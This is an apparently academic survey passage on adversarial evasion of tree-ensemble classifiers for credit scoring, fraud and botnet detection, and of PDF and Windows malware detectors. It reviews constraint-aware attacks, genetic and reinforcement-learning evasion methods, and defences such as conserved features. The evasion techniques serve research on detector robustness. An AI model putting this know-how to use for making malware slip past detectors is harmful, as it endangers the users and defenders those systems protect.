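A norm measures the size of a change but doesn't distinguish changes a loan applicant can make from impossible ones. Suppose a lender scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and tests its model with an L∞ budget of 0.1. If ages run from 0 to 120, the budget allows an attack to lower the applicant's age by 12 years, although the lender can check a date of birth. It allows a yes-or-no answer to change from 0 to 0.1, which isn't a valid answer, but not from 0 to 1, a change the applicant might be able to make just by lying. It also allows total debt to fall while every individual debt rises.

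Such impossible changes make many published results on tabular data hard to interpret. For example, *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) reports an attack that reduced a random forest's accuracy on German credit data from 72% to 45% with a tolerance of 0.2. A bank can't tell from the tolerance alone how many of the altered applications a customer could have submitted.

### What an attacker can change

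In a review of 53 papers, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of constraint:

- Mutability constraints fix some features, such as a date of birth. Others may move in only one direction. A botnet operator, for instance, can open more network connections but can't undo existing ones.
- Structural constraints concern single features. Ages are whole numbers within a range, and an applicant has exactly one marital status.
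- Relations connect several features. Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt, and a web address is at least as long as the host name it contains.

Some relations are complicated. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give one for loans from the US company Lending Club. The instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

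I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A $10,000 loan at 1% monthly interest over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack that lowers the loan to $9,000 must also lower the instalment to $298.93.

In payment fraud, one change can affect many features. Melo (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation*, points out that fraud models use aggregates over time as well as the details of each payment. If a fraudster lowers a payment from €400 to €390, the card's total for the day also falls by €10. Melo therefore updates the aggregated features to match each change during adversarial training.

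### Constraints in the integer program

The integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues describes an input by the outcomes of the model's tests, so simple constraints take only a line or two to add. Setting a feature's test variables to their original values fixes that feature. If a feature may only fall, every "below this threshold" test that is true must stay true. Every evasion of (3, 3) in the three-tree example raises a to at least 5, so fixing a or allowing it only to fall rules out every evasion of that input.

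Categories also need just one line. Suppose three yes-or-no features record whether an applicant owns a home outright, has a mortgage or rents, and hᵢ is 1 when feature i is 0. Exactly one feature must be 1, so

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 2.

For K categories, the sum is K − 1. Moving from renting to owning changes two features, so the L0 distance is 2. Giving each of these features a weight of ½ reduces it to 1.

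Relations between numbers take more work, because the program has no variable for a feature's value. Suppose a is an applicant's salary and b is total income, so b can't be less than a. The line q₂ ≤ p₁ says that if b is below 4, a must be below 4 too. This excludes the old optimum, (5, 3), but the program then returns (5, 4), where the salary still exceeds the income. An exact version adds variables a′ and b′ for the new values, which here lie between 0 and 10:

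- 4(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) ≤ a′ ≤ 10 − p₁ − 5p₂
- 3.5(1 − q₁) + 0.5(1 − q₂) ≤ b′ ≤ 10 − 0.5q₁ − 6q₂
- b′ ≥ a′

The first two lines keep each value in the interval that its tests describe, apart from the guard value at the upper ends. The third line is the relation. Under L1, the program now minimises |a′ − 3| + |b′ − 3|, which can be made linear with two extra variables. The optimum is (5, 5), at distance 4 instead of 2. Under L∞, the distance is still 2 because only the largest change to a single feature counts.

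An equation such as the one for total debt is also a single line. The nonlinear instalment formula becomes linear if the rate and term stay fixed. In the loan above, it reduces to I = 0.0332L.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, ran the attack of Kantchelian and colleagues on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, with constraints that each involve at most two features. The attack found no valid evasion in 20 hours. They describe it as using a logic solver, although the original is an integer program, and they don't report the model's size. OCEAN, a similar integer program, solved large problems in seconds, so the failure may be due to their set-up.

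### Pruning and penalties in heuristic searches

Veritas discards any leaf tuple whose box contains no valid record. In the salary example, it would immediately drop the cell with a ≥ 5 and b < 3.5.

Other searches turn each constraint into a penalty that measures how far a record is from satisfying it. Simonetto and colleagues use these rules:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| u ≤ v | max(0, u − v) |
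| u = v | \|u − v\| |
| u is one of several allowed values | distance to the nearest allowed value |
| A and B | sum of the two penalties |
| A or B | smaller of the two penalties |

For a ≤ b, the penalty is 2 at (5, 3), 1 at (5, 4) and 0 at (5, 5), so the search can follow the falling penalty toward records that satisfy the constraint. The MoEvA2 attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and randomly alters a population of candidate records, and keeps those that do best on three measures: the model's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty. It needs only the model's scores, so it works on tree ensembles.

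The starting population strongly affects whether the search finds valid records. MoEvA2 starts with copies of the original record, which already satisfies every constraint. When Ghamizi and colleagues instead started from random values and minimised only the penalties, the search never found a valid record in 4,000 attempts, probably because the starting points were too far from any valid one.

### Attackers with a budget

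The changes that constraints allow also differ in cost. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* goes further than the L0 weights of Kantchelian and colleagues by letting the cost of raising a feature differ from the cost of lowering it. If these costs give each feature its own range, the ranges still form a box, so verifiers such as merging and Veritas work without modification, but a box can't represent a budget that the features share.

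*Treant*, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, describes the attacker by a list of rewriting rules and a total budget. Each rule names a feature, the range of values where the rule applies, the amount the attacker may add or subtract, and the cost. Suppose a feature has the value 9, the model's threshold is 12, and one rule lets the attacker add up to 3 whenever the feature is between 6 and 10. Each use costs 1 and the budget is 2. Adding 3 first gives 12, which does not cross the threshold and is outside the rule's range, so the attacker cannot apply the rule again. The attacker can instead add 1 and then 3, reaching 13.

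For data on credit card defaults, their attacker can shorten a reported payment delay by a month, lower a bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars or raise the credit limit by 20,000. Each change is allowed only under certain conditions and has a cost of 10. They chose the rules to resemble plausible attacks, and say a real deployment would need rules from experts in the field.

Treant also trains trees against such an attacker. For each possible split, it sorts the training examples into those that always go left, those that always go right and those that the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the two leaf values, y_L and y_R, that minimise

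loss(left) + loss(right) + Σ max{ℓ(y_L, y), ℓ(y_R, y)},

where ℓ is the loss on one example with label y, and the sum covers the examples that can go either way. This is a convex problem for common losses, so the method doesn't have to list every combination of attacks. Further constraints ensure that later splits don't give the attacker a better option elsewhere in the tree.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) under attack at the largest budget tested. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. "Robust trees" are those of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, whose splitting rule checks only four arrangements of the attacked examples.

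| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Robust trees | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Credit card default | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Malware | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The robust trees did well against L∞ attacks on handwritten digits, but on census data they were barely better than guessing. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the attacks that the four arrangements leave out and to the lack of protection as the tree grows deeper. Some of Treant's lead over adversarial boosting may come from combining its trees in a random forest, since ordinary forests generally withstood these attacks better than ordinary boosted trees.

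### The cheapest path to a misclassification

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is a valid record, and each arrow is a possible change with its own cost. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost path from the original record to a misclassified one. Suppose each change in the salary example raises or lowers a or b by 1 and has a cost of 1. One lowest-cost path goes from (3, 3) through (3, 4), (4, 4) and (4, 5) to (5, 5), with a total cost of 4. It raises income before salary because (4, 3) is not a valid record.

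They search the graph for the lowest-cost evasion with A*, the algorithm that Veritas adapts. If A* never overestimates the remaining cost, the first evasion it selects is optimal. A lower bound on r* is a suitable estimate if each arrow costs as much as the distance it covers. This bound is easy to compute for linear models. A verifier could supply it for tree ensembles, but running one at every node of the graph might take too long.

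Kulynych and colleagues argue that estimates are necessary using a toy detector of Twitter bots that reads two features, each of which can move up to 30 steps either way. They say a full search without estimates could take up to 36 years. But this figure counts sequences of moves, and there are only 61² = 3,721 different records, which a computer could check almost instantly. Their argument holds for larger problems, since 20 such features give about 5 × 10³⁵ records.

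*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) also accounts for what the attacker gains, whereas a distance limit is the same regardless of the gain. A fraudster might spend €200 to hide a €5,000 theft but not a €100 one, so the same model can be safe for small payments and unsafe for large ones.

An altered record is usually required to keep its true label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. This is only one change under L0, but the bank would be right to reject the new application. According to the review, Kireev and colleagues reject the requirement and argue that an attack is a threat whenever the attacker reaches the goal with a feasible record. This is convincing for fraud, where the attacker only wants the money, but less so for loans, because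 an applicant who really pays off a debt and then gets approved has not evaded anything.

### Tests on credit and fraud models

Ghamizi and colleagues tested a system that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses to approve overdrafts. The system is a random forest of 500 trees with depth up to 8 and 80% accuracy on test data. Its input has 46 features, and a customer can change only 16 of them.

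They began with three attacks that ignore the constraints. One goes through the forest tree by tree and flips tests until the class changes. The other two are gradient attacks on a neural network trained to imitate the forest.

| Attack | Changed the class | Also valid |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping tests tree by tree | 74.9% | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD), on the imitation | 17.3% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, on the imitation | 80.0% | 0% |

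Repairing the records during the attack didn't help. A version of the tree-by-tree attack that kept fixed features unchanged and updated dependent ones changed the predicted class in 25.9% of attempts and produced valid records in 0.2%, but no attempt did both.

CoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that preceded MoEvA2, minimises a weighted sum of four terms, with a weight of 1,000 on the constraint penalties, 100 on obtaining a large overdraft, 2 on changing the class and 1 on staying close to the original. It found a valid evasion for 17.2% of 4,000 rejected requests, and one worth more than 1,000 currency units for 8.45%. The 4,000 searches took about 24 days.

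The fall from 80% to 8.45% overstates the effect of the constraints, since the earlier attacks also started from approved requests and had no minimum amount. Still, attacks that succeed on one rejected request in twelve expose a serious weakness for a bank, particularly because the amounts in successful attacks quickly rose to the maximum the system allows. The true share may be higher, because a genetic search can miss evasions.

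Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the forest on 4,000 of the evasions. Their attack, CoEvA2, then found none from 4,000 new starting points, and they call the system immune to it. As with training on Cube's examples, this doesn't show that a different attack would fail.

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Cartella and colleagues adapted the query attacks ZOO, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack to fraud detection. Cartella's team adjusted the threshold for success because fraud is rare, and checked that every value had the correct type. They also replaced the usual norm with one that reflects how likely a human inspector is to look at each feature, so an attacker can make large changes to features that inspectors rarely check.

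### How far success rates fall

On four datasets, Simonetto and colleagues compared attacks that use the constraints with attacks that ignore them. The loan data has 47 features (19 fixed) and 10 relations, and the botnet data has 756 features (324 fixed) and 360 relations. A valid evasion must satisfy the constraints and stay within an L2 budget. In the table, the attack that ignores constraints is PGD for neural networks and the tree-by-tree attack for forests.

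| Data | Model | Ignoring constraints: evades | Valid | MoEvA2: evades | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Neural network | 22.2% | 0% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Loans | Random forest | 11.9% | 0% | 61.8% | 41.5% |
| Botnet traffic | Neural network | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic | Random forest | 13.0% | 0% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | 11.3% | 8.5% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
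| Malware | Random forest | 52.0% | 0% | 100% | 39.3% |

On botnet traffic, enforcing the constraints reverses the ranking of the attacks. Against the random forest, the tree-by-tree attack evades more often than MoEvA2, but none of its evasions are valid. Against the neural network, PGD appears to succeed every time, but its evasions violate the constraints. The constraints make much less difference on phishing addresses, which have only 14 relations between features.

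On both datasets with two models, the forest is harder to evade than the network, whether one counts all evasions or only valid ones. The models are about equally accurate, so the comparison is fair in that respect. This reverses the ranking on handwritten digits, where tree ensembles were the easiest to evade.

However, a forest's score changes in steps, which gives a genetic search less guidance than a neural network's smooth score, so MoEvA2 may miss more evasions on forests. The result can also depend heavily on the length of the search. MoEvA2 evaded the botnet-detection network on 12.9% of inputs with 100 generations and on all of them with 1,000. An exact solver could measure how robust the forests are, at least on the datasets with mostly linear relations.

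Simonetto and colleagues also propose a defence that adds constraints. For pairs of important features, they add a binary feature that is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average. An attacker who pushes one feature past its average must update the new feature too. On the loan forest, the added features reduced MoEvA2's success rate from 41.5% to 19.7%, and combining them with adversarial retraining reduced it to 0.8%. On botnet traffic, the added features alone raised the success rate slightly, from 5.4% to 6.6%.

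This defence may be weaker than it looks. The system computes the new features from the old ones, so every real application automatically satisfies the new constraints. The constraints make the search harder for an algorithm that treats the new features as separate variables, but an attacker can recompute those features after each change to the old ones.

### Current practice

Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 address whether the altered records are feasible. Of the 53, 33 leave immutable features unchanged, 38 enforce types and ranges, and 28 enforce relations between features, but only 13 do all three.

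The attacks can produce a very high share of impossible records, which these counts don't measure. Thirteen of the papers rely on methods, mostly generative models, that are supposed to learn the relations from data. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding by Stoian and colleagues that up to 99% of the records from such models violate constraints.

An attack that enforces a list of constraints can still produce impossible records if the list is incomplete, and it misses real threats if the list is too strict. Even a record that satisfies every listed constraint may not correspond to a real object, which is a particular problem when the object must be a working file.

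The newer benchmark TabularBench discards adversarial examples that violate constraints. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combine a fast gradient attack with the genetic search MoEvA2, which runs only on inputs where the gradient attack fails. They designed the combination for neural networks. Only the genetic search is useful on a tree ensemble, so a benchmark that applies the combined attack to both kinds of model may overstate the robustness of the tree ensembles.

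### The case for unconstrained results

Kantchelian and colleagues worked with features directly because they wanted a guaranteed worst case for the model itself. This reasoning is sound for certificates because valid records are a subset of all inputs. Constraints can only remove evasions, so r* can only stay the same or rise, as it did from 2 to 4 under L1 in the salary example. A certificate computed without the constraints therefore also holds against every attacker who must obey them. The bank doesn't need a complete list of constraints, and a mistake in the list can't invalidate the proof.

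An evasion found without constraints may not remain valid once constraints are added. It proves that no verifier can certify the input at that distance, but the altered record may be impossible, as every altered record was in the bank's case.

A certificate also covers only changes within its distance, and an attacker's lowest-cost changes may be larger. In Calzavara and colleagues' attacker model for the census data, switching from "never worked" to "works without pay" costs 1 unit, while adding up to four hours to the working week costs 100. If each category is encoded as a yes-or-no feature, as is usual, the change in job status moves two features across their whole range, while the extra hours move one feature by a few percent. An L∞ certificate for changes of up to 0.1 would cover the extra hours but not the false job status.

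## Evading PDF and malware detectors

LT-Attack and the exact solvers return a feature vector, but a malware author needs a file that opens or runs, still does its damage, and has features the detector accepts. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. A function φ maps a file z to its vector φ(z). For software, φ usually cannot be inverted, because many files can have the same vector and there are many vectors that no file produces.

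Changing one feature of a file often changes others. Suppose the three-tree example detects malicious files, with class −1 meaning malicious. Let a be the number of pages and b the file size, and suppose each added page raises b by 0.25. The smallest evasion from (3, 3) is (5, 3), which means two more pages and no increase in size. No such file exists. Adding two pages gives (5, 3.5), which lies in the negative strip, and the detector still catches it. The attacker has to add four pages, reaching (7, 4), where the score is +1. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended part of the change side-effect features, and write the new vector as

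φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where T is the change to the file, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect. For two added pages, δ = (2, 0) and η = (0, 0.5).

They group the limits on the attacker into four kinds:

- Only some changes are available. For example, the attacker may be able to add content but not remove any.
- The altered file must still do what the original did. No general method can decide this for every program, so researchers check it by running tests.
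- The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive preprocessing. If the defender deletes unused code before classifying a file, an attack that relies on unused code fails.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a file-level attack can exist only if some feature vector allowed by the constraints evades the model. The converse holds if the attacker can turn every allowed vector into a file, which is roughly true of images but not of software. As with loan applications, a robustness certificate also holds for real files, but only those whose features stay within the certified distance of the original's. An attacker can easily push some features far beyond that distance by padding the file with content.

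### PDFrate and what the attacker knows

PDFrate was an online service that scored PDF files with a random forest of 1,000 trees. The score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". The forest used 202 features, such as the file size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked the live service with real files.

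PDFrate's developers had documented 135 of the features, and Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of those. They could set 35 freely, mostly dates and properties of text fields such as the author and title. They could only increase the other 33, mostly counts of objects. To avoid breaking the malicious code, they added content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers ignored.

They varied what the attacker knew about the training data and the type of model. An attacker without the training data used a substitute collection of similar files. The features were known in every case. They tested two attacks:

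- The mimicry attack picks a harmless file and sets every changeable feature of the malicious file to the harmless file's value. It does this for 30 harmless files and submits the result that scores best on the attacker's own model.
- The substitute attack trains a support vector machine (SVM), which has a gradient to follow. It lowers the SVM's score while also moving toward regions where harmless files are common, so that the vector doesn't drift too far from anything a real file could have.

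The table gives the median PDFrate score for 100 malicious files. Before the attacks, 97 of them had a score of 100%.

| What the attacker knows | Attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Mimicry | 42% |
| Features | Substitute | about 33% |
| Features and model type | Mimicry | 37% |
| Features and training data | Substitute | 29% |
| Features, training data and model type | Mimicry | 28% |

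At a 50% threshold, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed as harmless in every row except the first. Knowing the features was enough to cause most of the drop. The substitute attack worked even though its SVM, when trained on the attacker's own collection, classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. The attack's pull toward harmless files may have made up for the SVM's low accuracy.

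Extra knowledge was more useful for predicting whether an attack would work. An attacker with the right model type but the wrong data expected a median score of 18% and got 37%. With the right data, the attacker expected 29% and got 28%.

Side effects were large. For one file, the substitute attack's target features included a size of −426,760 bytes and an author's name of length zero. The resulting file was 26,782 bytes, up from 2,726, and its author's name had 11 characters because the target also included 11 characters of various kinds in that field. The file's features were still close enough to the target to be useful for evasion.

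Smutz and Stavrou, who developed PDFrate, had worried that an attacker could give the most important features random values typical of harmless files. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this attack on ten features. It severely reduced accuracy when they edited the feature vectors directly, but it hardly worked with real files because they could change only five of the ten features, and each change also altered other features.

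As a defence, Smutz and Stavrou added examples of the expected attack to the training data. This worked against that attack, but the retrained forest detected fewer than 10% of the files from the mimicry attack. Retraining on mimicry examples restored detection, so the defence depends on guessing the attack correctly.

Šrndić and Laskov say that the content they added is trivial to detect for a defender who knows what to look for. The attack lacks what Pierazzi and colleagues call robustness to preprocessing, because a defender could remove the added content before extracting features and stop the attack without retraining the forest.

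### Genetic search with a working-file check

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, dropped the feature vectors altogether and searched over files. Their system, EvadeML, needs only the detector's score. It starts with 48 randomly altered copies of a malicious PDF. Each change deletes an object in the file, or inserts or substitutes one from a harmless PDF. EvadeML then opens each copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and checks whether it still makes the same network requests as the original. Copies that no longer do so get the lowest possible fitness. The others get

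fitness = 0.5 − score,

so a positive value means that a working file has evaded PDFrate. The fittest copies go on to the next round, for up to 20 rounds.

Xu and colleagues tested EvadeML on 500 malicious files against a local copy of PDFrate, built from the 135 documented features, and Hidost, an SVM that checks which of 6,087 structural paths occur in a file. EvadeML evaded both detectors with all 500 files. On one desktop computer, evading PDFrate took just under six days, or about 16 minutes per file, and evading Hidost took about five minutes per file. The sandbox accounted for more than 90% of the time.

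Later files took less time because EvadeML reuses sequences of changes that worked before. One sequence, which inserts a single page, was enough for 155 of the 500 files to evade PDFrate. The hardest files needed up to 354 changes.

Inserting harmless pages into another file lowered its score from 0.998 to 0.43 and changed 25 features, including the number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70. When Xu and colleagues reset only that number to 0, the score rose by 0.39, to well above the threshold. Most malicious files in the training data had no fonts because they contained no text, which malware writers had no reason to add. The forest had learned to use the number of fonts because it separates the classes well in the training data, but an attacker can change it without affecting the malicious code.

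Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, corrected the 100% success rate originally reported against Hidost. They found a bug that made EvadeML evaluate this detector on the wrong feature vectors. After fixing it, they measured a success rate of 84% on 100 of the files, which is still a serious weakness.

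Xu and colleagues selected the 500 files from a collection of 10,980. They kept only files that both detectors caught, that their software could take apart and reassemble, and whose network activity appeared in the sandbox. The last condition removed the most files. Removing them probably doesn't make the attack look much easier than it is, because an attacker can build a sandbox that suits a particular piece of malware.

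For 388 of the 500 files, versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but only two evasions transferred from PDFrate to Hidost. Changing a file's structure also changes the counts that PDFrate uses, while adding pages and fonts has little effect on the paths that Hidost checks.

### Accept-or-reject answers

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) showed in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* that an attacker can evade a detector that hides its score, which Xu and colleagues had suggested might make their own search infeasible. The attacker sees only whether the detector accepts a file, much like someone who emails attachments to their own account to see which ones get through.

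Dang and colleagues turn yes-or-no answers into a number, as do the hard-label attacks that measure the distance to a boundary. They apply random changes to a file one after another and count the changes until the file stops being malicious (m) and until the detector accepts it (r). If m is 4 and r is 6, the file stops being malicious before the detector accepts it. If m is 5 and r is 3, the detector accepts the file after the third change while it is still malicious, so that version is an evasion.

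The attack tries 20 random sequences, keeps the most promising files from the sequences with the smallest gap r − m, and continues from those files. It finds m and r by binary search, which assumes that a broken file never starts working again and an accepted file is never rejected later. Both assumptions are plausible for random changes, which are unlikely to rebuild an exploit.

Dang and colleagues' attack evaded PDFrate and Hidost with all 500 files from the EvadeML study. Against PDFrate, it usually needed three to six rounds. It made up to 450 times fewer detector queries than a baseline that checks every random change. Against Hidost, it took five minutes per file, while the baseline took 6.7 hours. This time isn't comparable with EvadeML's, because they ran their sandbox on nine machines with 24 virtual machines each.

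They then made the detectors stricter by lowering the score at which a file counts as malicious, and limited each attack to 2,500 detector queries per file. The table shows the share of files that evaded detection.

| Detector and threshold | Random sequences | EvadeML's search | Accept-or-reject attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.35 instead of 0.5 | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| Hidost, −0.75 instead of 0 | 8% | 50% | 62% |

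The attack that received less information from the detector did better. Dang and colleagues think this is because m measures how close a file is to breaking, whereas EvadeML checks only whether it has broken. They also turned off EvadeML's reuse of successful changes, so the comparison understates the full system's performance.

Lowering the threshold only slows this kind of search, although it should barely affect accuracy on ordinary files. PDFrate's developers reported about the same accuracy at any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8. The best mimicry attack of Šrndić and Laskov reached a median score of 28% on the live service, which would also pass a threshold of 0.35.

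### When feature-space training protects against real files

Generating working malware for training takes a lot of computation, so most defences train on altered vectors instead. Tong and colleagues tested whether this protects against real files. They retrained four PDF detectors in two ways, once on files from EvadeML and once on vectors from a simple feature-space attack. That attack minimises

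f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²,

where f is the detector's score, x_M is the original malicious file's vector and λ sets the penalty for changing it. The attack changes one feature at a time until no single change helps. After each round of attacks, they added the new examples to the training data and retrained.

The table shows the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to find an evasion. SL2013 is the version of Hidost that Xu and colleagues attacked. The last column shows results under an additional constraint, explained below.

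| Detector | Original | Trained on EvadeML files | Trained on vectors | Vectors, with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (6,087 paths) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Newer Hidost (961 paths) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate features, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFrate features, yes-or-no | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |

Training on vectors from the feature-space attack was enough for the two detectors that use PDFrate's features, but it left large gaps in the robustness of the two that use structural paths. The attack could delete paths that the malicious code needs, so training on the resulting vectors prepares a detector for harmless files, perhaps leaving it less prepared for harmful ones.

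Tong and colleagues therefore identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. For example, if a PDF's harmful script runs when the file opens, the path to that script is conserved. They found eight such features in SL2013, seven in the newer Hidost and four in the version of PDFrate with binary features. They then repeated the training on vectors but held these features fixed. This raised the share of files that EvadeML could not get past the detector from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost.

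Ordinary feature selection doesn't reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved. A feature can predict malware well just because malware authors didn't bother to include something, such as fonts, and a conserved feature can also be common in harmless files.

Conserved features also make a poor detector by themselves. With only those eight features, SL2013 withstood EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless files.

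The detectors trained on EvadeML files did badly against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose harmless features to add, evaded most of them every time, although Tong and colleagues ran it on feature vectors without building the files. Detectors trained on vectors with conserved features withstood MalGAN in every case. Similarly, converting the PDFrate features from numbers to yes-or-no values stopped EvadeML completely, but a stronger version of the mimicry attack still evaded that detector.

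Conserved features are reliable only if the feature extractor can detect them. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that disguises keywords in a PDF so that PDFrate's feature extractor fails to detect them but a PDF reader still processes them. A detector that used only the conserved features then missed every file. The detector trained on vectors with those features held fixed still caught 98%, presumably because it had also learned to use other features.

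All four detectors in this study are SVMs, including the ones with PDFrate's features, so the percentages may not hold for forests. The idea carries over to tree ensembles, because the integer program for the smallest evasion can fix a conserved feature with a single line, just as it can fix a date of birth. The resulting r* would be a better guide to what a malware author can do, as long as nobody can trick the feature extractor.

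### Windows malware and the EMBER detectors

The standard target in research on Windows programs is a boosted-tree detector. *EMBER* (2018) is a public dataset of features from 1.1 million program files, published with a LightGBM model trained on it. With default settings, that model outperformed MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) reports that each file becomes a vector of 2,381 numbers, including counts of each byte value. Adding almost anything to a file changes many of these numbers at once, including some the attacker didn't intend to change.

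*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson et al., 2018) uses reinforcement learning to find changes that help malware evade a detector. At each step, a program called an agent picks one change from a list meant to leave the malware's behaviour intact. Over many attempts, it learns which sequences of changes tend to get files accepted. The attack doesn't require knowing what type of model the detector uses.

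An earlier version of this work, presented in 2017 as *Bot Vs Bot Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, trained an agent against boosted trees for 15 hours, over about 10,000 games of ten turns each. The accompanying paper calls the evasion rates modest and attributes them to more realistic conditions for the attacker.

Later agents did better. *MERLIN* (2022) reports that a deep Q-network, a standard learning method, evaded MalConv in 100% of attempts, the Grayscale detector in 98%, and the EMBER model in 67%. A second method, which adjusts the agent's choices directly, raised the EMBER rate to 74.2%. EMBER's boosted trees were still the hardest of the three to evade, the opposite of the ranking on handwritten digits. This may be because MalConv reads the bytes that the agent adds, while EMBER reduces the whole file to summary numbers. The agent may also be worse at attacking trees,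 and an exact solver can't settle the question without a list of the feature vectors that working programs can have.

Demetrio and colleagues take a different approach in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020). Their attack, GAMMA, adds content from harmless programs, which is more likely to lower the score than random bytes. A vector s records how much of each harmless piece to add, and a genetic algorithm looks for the s that minimises

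f(x ⊕ s) + λ · (size of the added content),

where x ⊕ s is the program with the content added and f is the detector's score. Larger values of λ give smaller, less conspicuous files that are more likely to be caught. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that GAMMA uses only two kinds of change, both of which add content without touching the original code.

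Even changes designed to be harmless can corrupt a program, and many earlier studies overestimated how safe they are, according to *AIMED-RL*, which presents another reinforcement-learning attack. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers ran the altered files. In their PDF studies, Xu et al. and Dang et al. ran the altered file for every evasion they counted.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested several attack generators and found the original 2018 EMBER model much easier to evade than modern classifiers and commercial antivirus products. None of the generators seemed able to evade the modern classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. Attack rates measured on the EMBER model are therefore weak evidence of how easily current detectors can be evaded.

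A newer dataset, *EMBER2024* (2025), also comes with a LightGBM detector, trained with 500 rounds of boosting and up to 64 leaves per tree. It catches 94.48% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files, but these figures are for unaltered files and don't measure how well the detector would withstand an attack. EvadeML got past PDFrate and Hidost even though both were also highly accurate on ordinary files.

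### What deployed systems add

A deployed detector can limit the number of queries, hide its scores, clean files before classifying them, run them in a sandbox and retrain on new malware. The studies above test detectors without most of these defenses. Xu and colleagues, for example, assume that the defender doesn't react to the thousands of variants an attacker submits, which is realistic only if the attacker has a private copy of the detector.

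Secrecy gave little protection in the PDF studies. PDFrate kept 67 of its 202 features secret, but Šrndić and Laskov's attack still worked. Dang and colleagues' attack succeeded even though the score was hidden. A strict query limit should help more against searches like theirs, but it would not stop the attacks on PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov prepared entirely offline, submitting each finished file only once.

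Cleaning files can be very effective against careless attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that some published attacks on Android malware detectors leave traces that simple checks can find, or add unused permissions that a defender can remove. Their own attack avoids this by transplanting working pieces of harmless apps into the malware. It takes minutes per app and evades both a well-known linear detector and a version hardened by spreading its weights over more features. Spreading the evidence more evenly seemed to help against small changes to images, but it was not enough against an attacker who can add a lot of content.

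Running the file addresses the problem more directly. Evasion would be impossible if a detector judged files by the same test the attacker uses to check that the malware works. In practice, a sandbox misses much of what files can do. In the sandbox of Xu and colleagues, only 1,414 of 9,688 PDF files whose code contained network calls showed any network activity. Some of the others needed a different PDF reader or a real network connection, and some may have detected that they were in a virtual machine.

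Results on commercial products are mixed. In Anderson's 2017 tests, altering the files reduced average detections from 35 to 25 among 62 antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal. The agent had never trained against those engines, so the drop shows some transfer. MERLIN trained its agents against one well-known commercial product and evaded it in up to 70% of attempts. The 2026 dataset study found that leading products resisted its attacks better than the rest. The study didn't check whether the altered programs still worked, so some of the files that evaded detection may have been harmless.
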